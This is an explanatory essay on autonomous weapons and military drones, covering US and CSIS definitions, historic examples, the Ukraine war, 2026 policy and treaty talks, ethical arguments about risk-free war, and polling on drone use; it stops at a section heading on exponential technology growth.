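# Military autonomy: why armed forces want people out of danger, and what fast-improving information technology means for weapons

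## What makes a weapon autonomous, and how autonomous are weapons already?

Military autonomy is the use of machines that carry out part or all of a military task without a person steering them. Examples include homing torpedoes, guns that shoot down incoming missiles, drones that follow a vehicle by camera, and software that proposes targets to a commander. Armed forces have used such machines since the Second World War. Interest has grown sharply since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Both armies in that war fly enormous numbers of small drones and have begun to automate some of the pilot's work.

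Armed forces are making weapons more autonomous because they want fewer of their own people killed and because the processors, cameras and sensors that a machine needs have become cheap. In interviews for the 2025 report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukrainian officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that their central aim is to take soldiers out of direct combat. Critics, including the International Committee of the Red Cross, fear weapons whose effects nobody can predict and want a ban on machines that target people. The two sides often mean different things by "autonomous weapons".

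### Uncrewed is not the same as autonomous

An uncrewed system (many sources say "unmanned") is a vehicle or craft with nobody aboard, whether a person or software steers it. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi north of Kharkiv, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. Robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and the surviving robots drove back behind Ukrainian lines. CSIS counts this as the first fully unmanned operation but notes that people operated the machines by remote control throughout, so the attack involved little autonomy.

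Three types of machine appear often in this war. An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers using its camera feed, usually flying it and its explosive charge straight into the target. A UGV, or uncrewed ground vehicle, hauls supplies, evacuates the wounded, lays mines or carries a gun. A loitering munition is an expendable flying weapon that circles an area until it or its operator finds a target.

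Nearly all of them depend on a radio link to the operator or to satellite navigation, and jamming cuts that link with radio interference. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper, describes the link as a tether and says that most of today's machines fall out of the sky or drift off course without it. Jamming does far less to a drone that can finish its flight alone, which is a large part of the military appeal of autonomy, apart from saving lives.

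Asking whether a weapon is autonomous is useful only if the question specifies a function. An attack involves several functions: moving, navigating, finding possible targets, selecting one and striking it. Software can perform any of these while people perform the rest. One drone may hold its height and fly home by itself but still need a pilot to notice a truck under the trees. Another may need a pilot to fly it towards the truck and mark it as the target, then steer itself over the last few hundred metres (terminal guidance).

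### The test in Directive 3000.09

Lawyers and diplomats care most about two of those functions, selecting and attacking. The usual reference point is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and a revised version took effect in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". It expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they need no further input to attack.

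A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only targets that a human has selected. It may steer and track by itself on the way.

A second set of terms describes the same weapons by the human's role. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks unless its supervisor stops it. With a human *out of* the loop, the person has no part in the attack after launch. The first category roughly matches semi-autonomous weapons, and the other two roughly match autonomous weapons.

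The test does not depend on how technically sophisticated a weapon is. A drone that uses a neural network to track a tank is semi-autonomous if its pilot chose the tank, and a crude device with no artificial intelligence can be fully autonomous. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) makes the same point about AI, and explains that the distinction matters because whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The test gives these results for five weapons.

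| Weapon | What steers it | What selects the target | Status under the US test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV drone | Pilot | Pilot | Remotely controlled |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Pilot, then software | Pilot | Semi-autonomous |
| Mk-24 torpedo (1943) | Its own circuitry | Aircrew | Semi-autonomous |
| Phalanx ship gun in automatic mode | Its own computer | Its own computer, under supervision | Autonomous, human on the loop |
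| Harpy anti-radar weapon | Its own computer | Its own computer | Autonomous, human out of the loop |

### Eighty years of narrow autonomy

The weapons in the last three rows of the table are old. In 1943 Allied aircraft began dropping the Mk-24, an American homing torpedo whose makers called it a mine to keep its nature secret. Hydrophones (underwater microphones) around its body picked up the noise of a submarine's propeller, and a simple circuit turned the torpedo toward the louder side. Nobody steered it after the drop, but it counts as semi-autonomous in today's terms because the aircrew had spotted the submarine and chosen to attack it.

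Some ship defence guns can select targets and fire automatically, because a missile flying just above the waves leaves a crew only seconds to react. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-directed gun in service since 1980, has an automatic mode in which its radar detects incoming objects, its computer works out from their speed and course which ones threaten the ship, and the gun fires at them. Sailors switch the mode on and can switch it off, but no one approves individual shots.

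The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from around 1990, operates without even a human supervisor. It flies to an area, circles, and dives on a radar whose emissions match a type in its memory. The people who launch it choose the area and the kinds of radar to attack, but not the particular radar it destroys.

The designers of all three weapons made autonomy easier to achieve by choosing targets that give off one strong signal against a plain background. A propeller is loud in a quiet sea, very little except a missile flies at a warship that fast and that low, and a working radar broadcasts its position. None of these weapons has to distinguish a soldier from a farmer, or a working tank from a burnt-out one.

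The best-known attempt to count such weapons, now dated, is *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, published in 2017 by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They gathered data on 381 military systems and found autonomy in five kinds of function: mobility, targeting, intelligence gathering, working with other systems, and monitoring the machine's own condition. Far fewer weapons could both find and attack targets without a person, and most of those were defensive systems supervised by operators, like the Phalanx. Loitering munitions were the only offensive type the researchers knew of that could do so, and people still set the area, flying time and class of target beforehand.

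Boulanin and Verbruggen also found that automatic target recognition, the software that detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data, dated back to the 1970s and still performed badly in cluttered scenes and poor weather. They worked from open sources, so they could count only what manufacturers and governments chose to reveal. Their survey is still the obvious place to start for a picture of military autonomy before the drone war in Ukraine.

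### How much have armies fielded?

Weapons are less autonomous than the headlines suggest, judging by the two CSIS papers. In the first, from 2025, CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and concluded that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine. CSIS defines autonomy as the ability of a system to reach its goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. The main reason it gives is that the technology was not good enough. Sensors failed in harsh weather, and software struggled with fast-moving or camouflaged targets.

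Ukrainian forces used software to recognise vehicles in drone footage, track them, and steer drones over the final approach. The software seldom handled the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking targets, and people still made the decision to attack. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, equal to about half of one per cent of the nearly two million drones its factories built that year. Manufacturers usually have an incentive to exaggerate the autonomy of their products, so the finding that autonomy was limited is somewhat more credible because it rests partly on their testimony.

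A year later the assessment had changed only slightly. "Despite the marketing noise, no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy," CSIS wrote in 2026, using "edge" to mean aboard the weapon itself. By then target recognition and navigation aids had become routine in Ukraine. Drones flew roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, but autonomous weapons did very little of the striking. A typical strike with one FPV drone took three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer to prepare the charge and a commander to make the decision.

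The 2026 paper is not quite consistent about whether any weapon is fully autonomous yet. It calls Russia's V2U drone the closest anyone has come to full autonomy, but a few pages later it warns that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements can be true only if "fully autonomous" means something less than "end-to-end".

People throughout the debate slip between two very different standards for autonomy. CSIS's standard for end-to-end autonomy requires a weapon to take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without satellites, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike it. Directive 3000.09 requires only that a weapon select and engage targets, by whatever means, without further human input. The Harpy meets the directive's standard but falls far short of CSIS's. Someone who says autonomous weapons have existed for decades and someone who says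 nobody has built one yet may therefore agree on all the facts.

Even with an agreed threshold for autonomy, the count would be uncertain. A News notes that public information often does not establish how far a person was involved in a given attack. Many drones have adjustable autonomy, so wreckage may show that a drone carried software able to select a target, but it will rarely show whether the crew had switched it on.

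### Why the definition changes the count

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from its special review only if the weapon has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. A weapon with both modes counts as autonomous for purposes of review, even if its crews never use the autonomous mode. A tally of autonomous weapons based on what they can do will therefore be higher than one based on what crews let them do, though both are valid.

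Other boundaries are set by convention. The directive leaves out mines, although a mine, once triggered, explodes with no human in the loop. It also leaves out munitions that an operator guides by hand, which seem to include ordinary FPV drones. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets based on "sensor processing rather than human input". Taken literally, this description covers many old weapons as well as the new ones that worry campaigners. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed definition as a critical gap in the Pentagon's drive to put AI into weapons.

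The most consequential proposal is to include command-post software in the definition of an autonomous weapon. Both armies in Ukraine use programs that merge feeds from many sensors into one map and help coordinate drones. CSIS expects such programs to start choosing targets and assigning weapons to them without an operator in the loop. It argues that the software would then make the lethal decision, so a definition based only on the drone would be too narrow. A thousand simple drones, each obeying an order to strike one point on the map, would all pass as non-autonomous even if no human had picked any of the points. CSIS therefore proposes counting as autonomous any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is aboard a munition or is the software that commands one.

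This is a sensible reading of the existing test, since it applies the same criterion to a program as to a torpedo. But the paper's next sentence widens the scope to any agent in the armed forces "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That is a problem because it would cover much more, including tools that only draw up lists for people to check. The standard example is Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which journalists report the Israeli army has used to identify supposed targets in Gaza. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) classes them as targeting support and warns against confusing them with weapons that decide and attack alone.

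The distinction is clear on paper, but less clear in practice if the person checking the list has to get through twenty names a minute and approves them all, a risk that campaigners for a treaty also raise. Still, the narrower version of the proposal is more useful, because a definition that covered every program with some influence on a strike would be almost useless for judging how much control people have given up.

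### The rules at the end of 2026

American policy allows autonomous weapons and does not require a human in the loop. The Department of Defense requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves room for argument about what is appropriate. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must break off or request more input from the operator.

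The directive relies mainly on review by senior officials. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the setting restarts the process. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems, such as the Phalanx, that protect bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at objects, not at people.

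On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a National Security Presidential Memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published in June, put the deadline in early September. The new version was still unpublished at the end of September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Washington Post, and none seems to have appeared by early December. Nobody outside the government can therefore say what the update changes or whether officials have finished it.

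In April 2026 the US military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. The new text foresees a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or from in the loop to on the loop. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, also includes the Pentagon's reply that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That is consistent with the doctrine, because the passage is in a chapter on the future. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon then took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous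 weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office in charge of teaching the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. The tenets are also set out in a memo, not a binding instruction. The survey covers surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons, so it offers little evidence about Directive 3000.09 itself.

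No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed by consensus on elements for a future instrument. Adevărul reports that on the last day the United States and Russia pressed for changes for some 15 hours behind closed doors, with teams of lawyers that smaller delegations could not match. To reach consensus, the group dropped requirements that autonomous weapons work predictably and reliably and that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

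The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the following morning. More than 100 states wanted a new treaty. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which relays The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the proceedings and the United States would not support binding rules. Because the convention works by consensus, a few objectors were enough to block agreement.

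The delegates settled for a mandate to develop an instrument over two years and to recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The Red Cross pointed to a call for negotiations that 163 states had backed in the General Assembly a month earlier. Meanwhile, the general law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, and the people and states that use such a weapon are responsible for what it does.

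## Why do armed forces want to keep their people out of danger?

Armed forces have four main reasons for replacing people with machines. Voters may turn against a war that kills too many of their soldiers. Commanders have a duty to protect their troops, even when the public isn't paying attention. Some armies are running short of soldiers. And people are expensive to train, protect and rescue. Several of these reasons usually apply at once, but each favours a different kind of machine.

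A government worried about voters will pay a lot to keep its own death toll low, so a small fleet of expensive aircraft flown by pilots on another continent suits it well. A commander who feels a duty to protect soldiers should use a machine for any job it can do as well as a person, including dull ones such as clearing mines or hauling ammunition. An army short of soldiers gains less from remote control, because each machine still needs an operator. It needs cheap machines that a few people can run in large numbers, so it has the strongest reason to automate. If money is the main concern, the best machine is one that its owner can lose without having to recover it.

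### What it cost to rescue two airmen

Iranian air defences shot down an F-15E, a two-seat American strike aircraft, before dawn on 3 April 2026. (CENTCOM's *U.S. Continues Strikes into Iran After Successful Rescue of F-15E Aircrew* (2026) gives the date as 2 April, which it still was in the United States.) The pilot and the weapons systems officer ejected and landed miles apart. CSIS uses their rescue, which it says took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, to illustrate the burden of putting people at risk. It writes that sending robots to the edge of the fight and pulling people back makes "both economic and moral sense".

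The figure of 155 aircraft is right, but it covers the rescue of only one of the two men. According to an official account by Vergun (2026), *Leaders Praise Troops Who Rescued Downed Airmen in Iran*, 21 aircraft went in first and recovered the pilot. The 155 flew in a second mission, for the weapons officer, and many of them were there to trick the Iranians into searching the wrong places. According to President Trump's breakdown in Military Times' *The rescue mission that brought 2 F-15E Strike Eagle crew members home* (2026), the second force included 64 fighters, 48 refuelling tankers, four bombers and only 13 rescue aircraft. Ynetnews' *Broken back, no food, Iranian forces closing in* (2026) reports that 92 troops went in to get the weapons officer.

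No American died in either mission, though gunfire wounded crew members aboard a rescue helicopter. An A-10 attack aircraft escorting the first mission took heavy fire and crashed in Kuwait after its pilot ejected. During the second, two MC-130J transport aircraft sank into soft ground and American forces blew them up. They also destroyed four small helicopters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026). The same paper cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate of between $1.9 billion and $3.3 billion for American equipment losses in the whole war up to 1 August.

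By August the United States had also lost at least 45 MQ-9 Reapers, large remotely piloted aircraft, in operations against Iran. None had a crew to rescue, but at roughly $30 million each, they cost well over a billion dollars in total. A Reaper also couldn't simply have replaced the F-15E, because it is a slow propeller aircraft, easily shot down by air defences that a fast jet has some chance of surviving. The burden of rescuing crews is an argument for uncrewed aircraft only on missions that they can fly.

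The rescue also shows that the four motives can conflict. Sending 92 people into Iran for one man would be hard to justify if the only aim were to keep expected American deaths low. Trump said some of his military advisers preferred not to do it, but he went ahead on the principle that American forces leave nobody behind. That promise also has a military use. Kim Campbell, a retired A-10 pilot, told Military Times that aircrew can do their jobs well because they know someone will come for them. As long as people fly over enemy territory, an air force has to keep rescue crews ready to follow them.

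### The beliefs behind the American arsenal

American politicians have worried about casualties since Vietnam. Kaempf's *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War* opens with Henry Kissinger's 1999 remark that America was no longer willing to take casualties. The political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia MacDonald argue in *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025) that this worry mattered more than technical merit in deciding which uncrewed weapons the United States bought.

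Schneider and MacDonald's book grew out of interviews with American troops who called in air strikes during the war on terror. At one base, just after Marines had explained why they distrusted remotely piloted aircraft for strikes close to their own side, one of them said that they might not like it, but unmanned was inevitable. Schneider and MacDonald wanted to know where this confidence came from, since each of these aircraft existed because someone had chosen to pay for it.

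They argue that neither better technology nor more money adequately explains why armed forces buy the uncrewed weapons they do. Radios, radar and computers were necessary, but they do not explain why the United States bought remotely piloted aircraft rather than conventional long-range missiles, why it did so little to improve its mines, or why the Air Force, a service run by pilots, led the way. More money may buy more uncrewed weapons, but that does not explain which ones.

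Their own explanation rests on two beliefs. The first is that technology advances in sudden revolutions and that whoever exploits a revolution first wins. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for decades, was its leading advocate. In the 1980s his office translated Soviet research on automation and used it to promote long-range sensors and precision weapons, and he cultivated junior officers and civilians who later rose to senior posts. The second belief is casualty aversion, which Schneider described in a Hoover Institution discussion as the idea that the public "will only support war if it means that we don't lose American lives". Ray Kurzweil's 2005 case for taking people out of weapons draws on both beliefs.

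But they competed for funding. Believers in a military revolution wanted to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it, which favoured missiles and other munitions. Advocates of force protection, or reducing the risk to one's own troops, wanted to keep Americans out of reach. The first group did well in the 1991 Gulf War. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq shifted money towards the Predator drone and its larger successor, the Reaper. With no American aboard, these aircraft could watch and strike insurgents who had little means of shooting them down.

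Schneider and MacDonald argue that the United States paid for these precise, costly aircraft by neglecting cruise missiles, ballistic missiles, mines and other munitions more useful against an equally strong enemy. They conclude that American drones are poorly suited to a war like Ukraine's, where large numbers of cheap weapons are an advantage.

Reviewers admire the research in *The Hand Behind Unmanned* but doubt parts of its explanation. In a review published by Air University Press, Hutto finds the book's causal explanation ambiguous. The book credits individuals who championed particular weapons, but they succeeded only when a war suited those weapons, so Vietnam, the Gulf War and the war on terror may have mattered more than anyone's beliefs. Coventry (2026), in his review, complains that the book almost ignores the CIA, which pioneered the Predator, and that it never sets out a remedy.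 The CIA would have been a good test of the book's claim that the culture of each service held drones back, because it has no tradition of fighter pilots to defend. Its early interest in drones might well support that claim.

Rhodes's review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* raises what looks like the most damaging objection to the book's argument about casualty aversion. The Predator was not a technical marvel, but it could stay over a place for longer than commanders could sustain with crewed aircraft, which was what they needed in a manhunt. Long endurance is a technical merit, and it comes partly from having no pilot aboard to get tired. If commanders bought Predators mainly to watch a road all day, casualty aversion explains less than the book claims.

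Troops on the ground also complicate the idea of force protection. A drone keeps its pilot far from danger, but the infantry it supports have a stake in the choice of aircraft too, because a strike that misses by fifty metres can kill them. In Schneider and MacDonald's earlier interviews, ground troops said they preferred crewed aircraft for close air support, partly because they trusted them more. *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), a reply from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, accepts that the drones of the time had limitations but argues that troops would learn to trust better ones.

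Research on public opinion also gives reason to question whether the public is averse to casualties. *Military Robots* (McCafferty, 2016), a monograph by a US Army major, reviews several decades of this research. John Mueller found in 1973 that support for the Vietnam War had followed much the same course as support for the Korean War, with no unusual collapse. Eric Larson, in a 1996 study for the research organisation RAND, compared wars from the Second World War to Somalia and concluded that the public's willingness to accept casualties depends mostly on whether it expects to win and thinks the goal worthwhile. On his account, that is why Americans accepted hundreds of thousands of deaths in the Second World War but not eighteen in Mogadishu.

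Schneider and MacDonald's argument can hold despite this, because officials who wrongly believe that voters will not tolerate casualties will still buy weapons to avoid them. But casualty aversion better explains weapons bought for wars of choice, in which the benefits are vague and success is uncertain, than weapons bought for a war of national survival.

### Ukraine's shortage of soldiers

Ukrainian officials, whose country is fighting for its survival, give a different reason for wanting machines. They told CSIS that Russia has far more people, while Ukraine is short of soldiers and of the time and resources to train them. People also get tired, suffer under stress and cope badly with foul weather, so a unit can become much weaker even without casualties. CSIS calls the officials' aim of taking soldiers out of direct combat an "existential necessity", although Ukraine had not put it into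 a written strategy at the time of the interviews.

A country in this position can accept losing machines but not people, and it treats its operators' time as scarce. Ukraine has therefore bought millions of small drones that are attritable, meaning cheap enough to lose in large numbers. A typical FPV strike takes three to six people, which is a lot for such a country even if all of them stay in a bunker. Software that takes over part of the flying may eventually let a crew handle more drones, and it already widens the pool of people who can fly them. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in thirty minutes to a day, whereas training used to take many hours of flying.

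This is why Ukraine and the United States can share the goal of keeping people out of danger and yet have such different arsenals. The remotely piloted Reaper solved the American problem of the 2000s because its crew was safe in Nevada. It would do little for Ukraine, which could not buy enough Reapers and would still have to find crews for them.

*Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that machines are unlikely to solve a shortage of soldiers for long. When two sides have similar technology and each is fighting for its existence, it argues, each responds to the other's escalation until their machines offset each other and the side with more people regains its advantage. Ukraine's experience partly supports this, because Russia soon had masses of drones too. But an army without drones would presumably need even more soldiers against an enemy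 that had them, so machines may be the only way for the smaller country to stay in the war, even if they can't replace infantry.

### Strawser's duty to avoid unnecessary risk

Bradley Strawser, an American philosopher and former Air Force officer, argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that commanders would in many cases have a moral duty to use drones even if voters did not care about casualties, soldiers were plentiful and rescues cost nothing. He based this argument on what he called the principle of unnecessary risk.

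1. It is wrong to order someone to take a potentially lethal risk for a good end if less risky means would achieve that end just as well, other things being equal.
2. Flying over enemy territory exposes a crew to a potentially lethal risk, and flying the aircraft remotely removes nearly all of it.
3. On some justified missions a remotely piloted aircraft can do the job without a significant loss of capability, and without wronging anyone else.
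4. On those missions, therefore, commanders are obliged to use the remotely piloted aircraft.

The first premise is hard to deny. Few people would defend an officer who sent a soldier to defuse a bomb by hand when a suitable robot was available. Strawser concluded that anyone who wants to keep people in the cockpit must give a reason.

The argument applies only to justified military action, since no weapon can make an unjust attack acceptable. It also fails wherever the machine does the job worse, which excludes many missions. Strawser was defending aircraft that a human pilots remotely. He was willing to grant that weapons choosing their own targets would be wrong, and he denied that using remotely piloted aircraft must lead to them. Extending his principle to autonomous weapons requires a version of the third premise that he did not defend.

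### Kahn's paradox of riskless warfare

In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the legal scholar Paul Kahn attacked the idea of fighting without risk. He had in mind NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, in which no allied airman died in combat. Most soldiers have done nothing to deserve death, and many are conscripts. Kahn argued that they may still kill each other in self-defence, because each threatens the other. If one side can kill without being in any danger, it loses that justification. Its use of force then looks more like policing, and police may not kill people merely for wearing an enemy uniform. The paradox is that a state naturally tries to protect its soldiers, but if it succeeds completely, it undermines their right to kill.

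Strawser replies that the right to kill in war depends on whether the target is liable to attack, not on whether both sides share the risk. He follows the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who holds that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause make themselves liable to attack by contributing to it, while those resisting them do not. On this view, a defender owes an aggressor no fair chance, just as a police officer owes none to a gunman firing into a crowd.

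Facts about drones won't settle this disagreement about the ethics of war. But if Kahn is right, his objection also applies to cruise missiles, artillery that outranges the enemy's and bombers flying too high to be hit. War had become nearly riskless for one side well before the Reaper drone. Kaempf quotes Chris Gray's claim that a young American was safer serving in the 1991 Gulf War than staying at home, where the dangers included car accidents and murder.

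The paradox is also much weaker in a war like Ukraine's. Russian and Ukrainian drone crews hunt one another, each army's infantry is within reach of the other's weapons, and Russian missiles fall on Ukrainian cities. Sparing a soldier the danger of one task does not make the war riskless for his side. Kahn's argument is strongest when a powerful state strikes people who cannot strike back.

### Sparrow's objections and the risk to civilians

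Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, has made several objections that bear on Strawser's third premise. In *Killer Robots* (2007) he argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. He thought that if a weapon chose its own targets in ways nobody could predict, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and pointless to blame the machine. Governments can answer, as they did in Geneva in 2026, that the people and states who use such a weapon are responsible for what it does. That settles who is responsible in law, but Sparrow was asking whether the commander deserves the blame, which depends on how well he could foresee what the weapon would do. A commander who sent an old Harpy to hunt radars in a known area could foresee quite a lot.

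Armies prize courage, loyalty and a willingness to sacrifice. In *War without Virtue?* (2013), Sparrow doubted that drone operators, who fight from an office, could have or develop these virtues in the usual way. He may be right about the effect on military culture, but that seems a poor reason to send a pilot within range of enemy missiles, because endangering people only to keep them brave is close to what the principle of unnecessary risk forbids.

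The more serious worry is that protecting soldiers may endanger civilians. Soldiers who fight from further away may see less and make more mistakes, which shifts the danger from them to the people below. The sociologist Martin Shaw called this risk-transfer war. In Kosovo, NATO at first kept its aircraft above about 15,000 feet, out of reach of many Serbian weapons. Human Rights Watch later counted around 500 civilian deaths from the bombing, though how many of them resulted from the altitude is disputed. Kahn added that an enemy who cannot reach the soldiers may instead attack civilians on the soldiers' own side.

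Defenders of drones reply that removing the pilot can help civilians, because a closer look no longer endangers the pilot. A crew watching a house for six hours through a Reaper's camera doesn't need to fire in self-defence and can wait until the children leave. Public pressure may also encourage armed forces to spare civilians. Walsh (2013), in *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force*, found evidence that people tolerate civilian deaths less when an attack involves precision weapons, apparently because they expect such weapons to avoid killing civilians.

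The reply works only if someone is watching carefully. It supports using the remotely piloted aircraft that Strawser had in mind, but gives much less support to a drone that finds its own target after jamming has cut the link, because nobody can then see that the children have come back. The operator is equally safe in both cases, but civilians may be in more danger from the second drone. Strawser's duty to one's own troops therefore supports autonomy only if the software protects bystanders about as well as a human crew would, and that has to be shown for each weapon and setting.

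### Are wars without casualties easier to start?

Another objection is that machines may save soldiers in any given battle but will lead to more battles. Sparrow made it in *Predators or Plowshares?* (2009), and it is common among critics of drones. A democratic government has a strong reason to avoid war when it expects its soldiers to die, and that reason weakens if machines take their place. In a 1985 RAND study that McCafferty reviews, Mark Lorell and Charles Kelley treated this as an advantage, reasoning that fewer casualties would give a president and Congress more options for intervening in the Third World.

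Opinion polls cannot show whether drones make people more willing to fight. CNAS (2016) lists several polls in which majorities favoured drone strikes, including a Gallup poll of February 2013 in which 65 per cent of Americans agreed with strikes on terrorists overseas. But the same people might have supported bombing by crewed aircraft. To isolate the weapon's effect, researchers have to vary only the weapon in the scenario they give people.

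In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), Walsh and Schulzke ran an experiment with more than 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read about a fictional conflict. The researchers randomly varied whether American forces would attack with drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. They also varied the purpose of the attack: fighting terrorists, humanitarian intervention, restraining an aggressive state or supporting an ally threatened from within.

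Drones raised support for using force by a fairly small amount under all four purposes. Walsh and Schulzke compare the increase to the similar-sized gap between men and women, with men more willing to support force. The purpose of the war also had a large effect, and counterterrorism attracted particular support. They concluded that drones would probably not tip public opinion in favour of war in most circumstances, though even a modest shift could matter if the country were closely divided. The experiment was large and sensibly designed, but people who take paid surveys online are not a representative sample of voters, and reading about an invented war is very different from living through a real one.

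People who read that the military has chosen drones may also infer other things about the conflict, such as that the area is too dangerous for ground troops. Their support would then reflect those inferences as well as the choice of weapon. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) reports three new experiments that repeated and extended the earlier study and were designed to prevent such inferences. The experiments led participants to believe that the weather had determined whether the attack would use drones or ground troops. Support then did not differ between the two.

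The result is more convincing because James Igoe Walsh worked on both studies and was in effect correcting himself. But the correction may go too far. If the choice of weapon depends on that day's weather, a reader could reasonably expect troops to go in when the weather changes, and so might expect casualties in either version. The experiments tested the choice of weapon for an attack more directly than the prospect of a whole war without casualties.

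*Prone to Drone*, a Purdue University dissertation, found the opposite. In its experiments, which varied the amount and type of risk, participants saw drones as less risky than ground forces and therefore supported military action more. Together, the experiments suggest that drones have a small effect on public support for force, and possibly none. They are weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, which people may well distrust for reasons unrelated to casualties.

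But public opinion is only one restraint on a government. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that it did not need approval to continue operations in Libya beyond the legal time limit, partly on the grounds that they involved no American ground troops and no serious threat of American casualties. Critics who fear easier wars probably have more reason to worry about this than about voters' enthusiasm, because leaders may never have to persuade the public if a war is safe enough for their own side that they can avoid a legislative vote on it.

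A lower threshold for using force would not always be bad. Walsh and Schulzke point out that it could make humanitarian interventions easier, and governments have sometimes stood by during massacres partly because they feared losing soldiers. Losing a machine instead of a person can also make it easier not to retaliate. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found that much harder to say if a pilot had been killed or captured.

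## Which information technologies are improving exponentially, and how fast?

Armed forces wanted to keep their people out of danger long before cheap electronics made it possible to build a machine that could recognise a truck. Forecasters of robotic warfare commonly assume that these electronics will keep improving exponentially. Some of the technologies in a weapon are improving exponentially, though more slowly than the boldest forecasts require, while others, such as batteries and explosives, are not.

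### Why the doubling time matters so much

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The usual formula uses the doubling time, T:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here N₀ is the starting amount and N(t) is the amount after time t. If computing power doubles every two years, it is four times as great after four years and 32 times as great after ten. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year has a doubling time of ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, so one that grows by 41 per cent a year doubles roughly every two years.

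Because the doubling time, T, is in the exponent, a small error in T produces a large error in a long forecast. Over five years, a technology that doubles every 18 months improves about tenfold, and one that doubles every 30 months improves fourfold. Over 25 years, they improve by factors of about 100,000 and 1,000.

### Singer's billion

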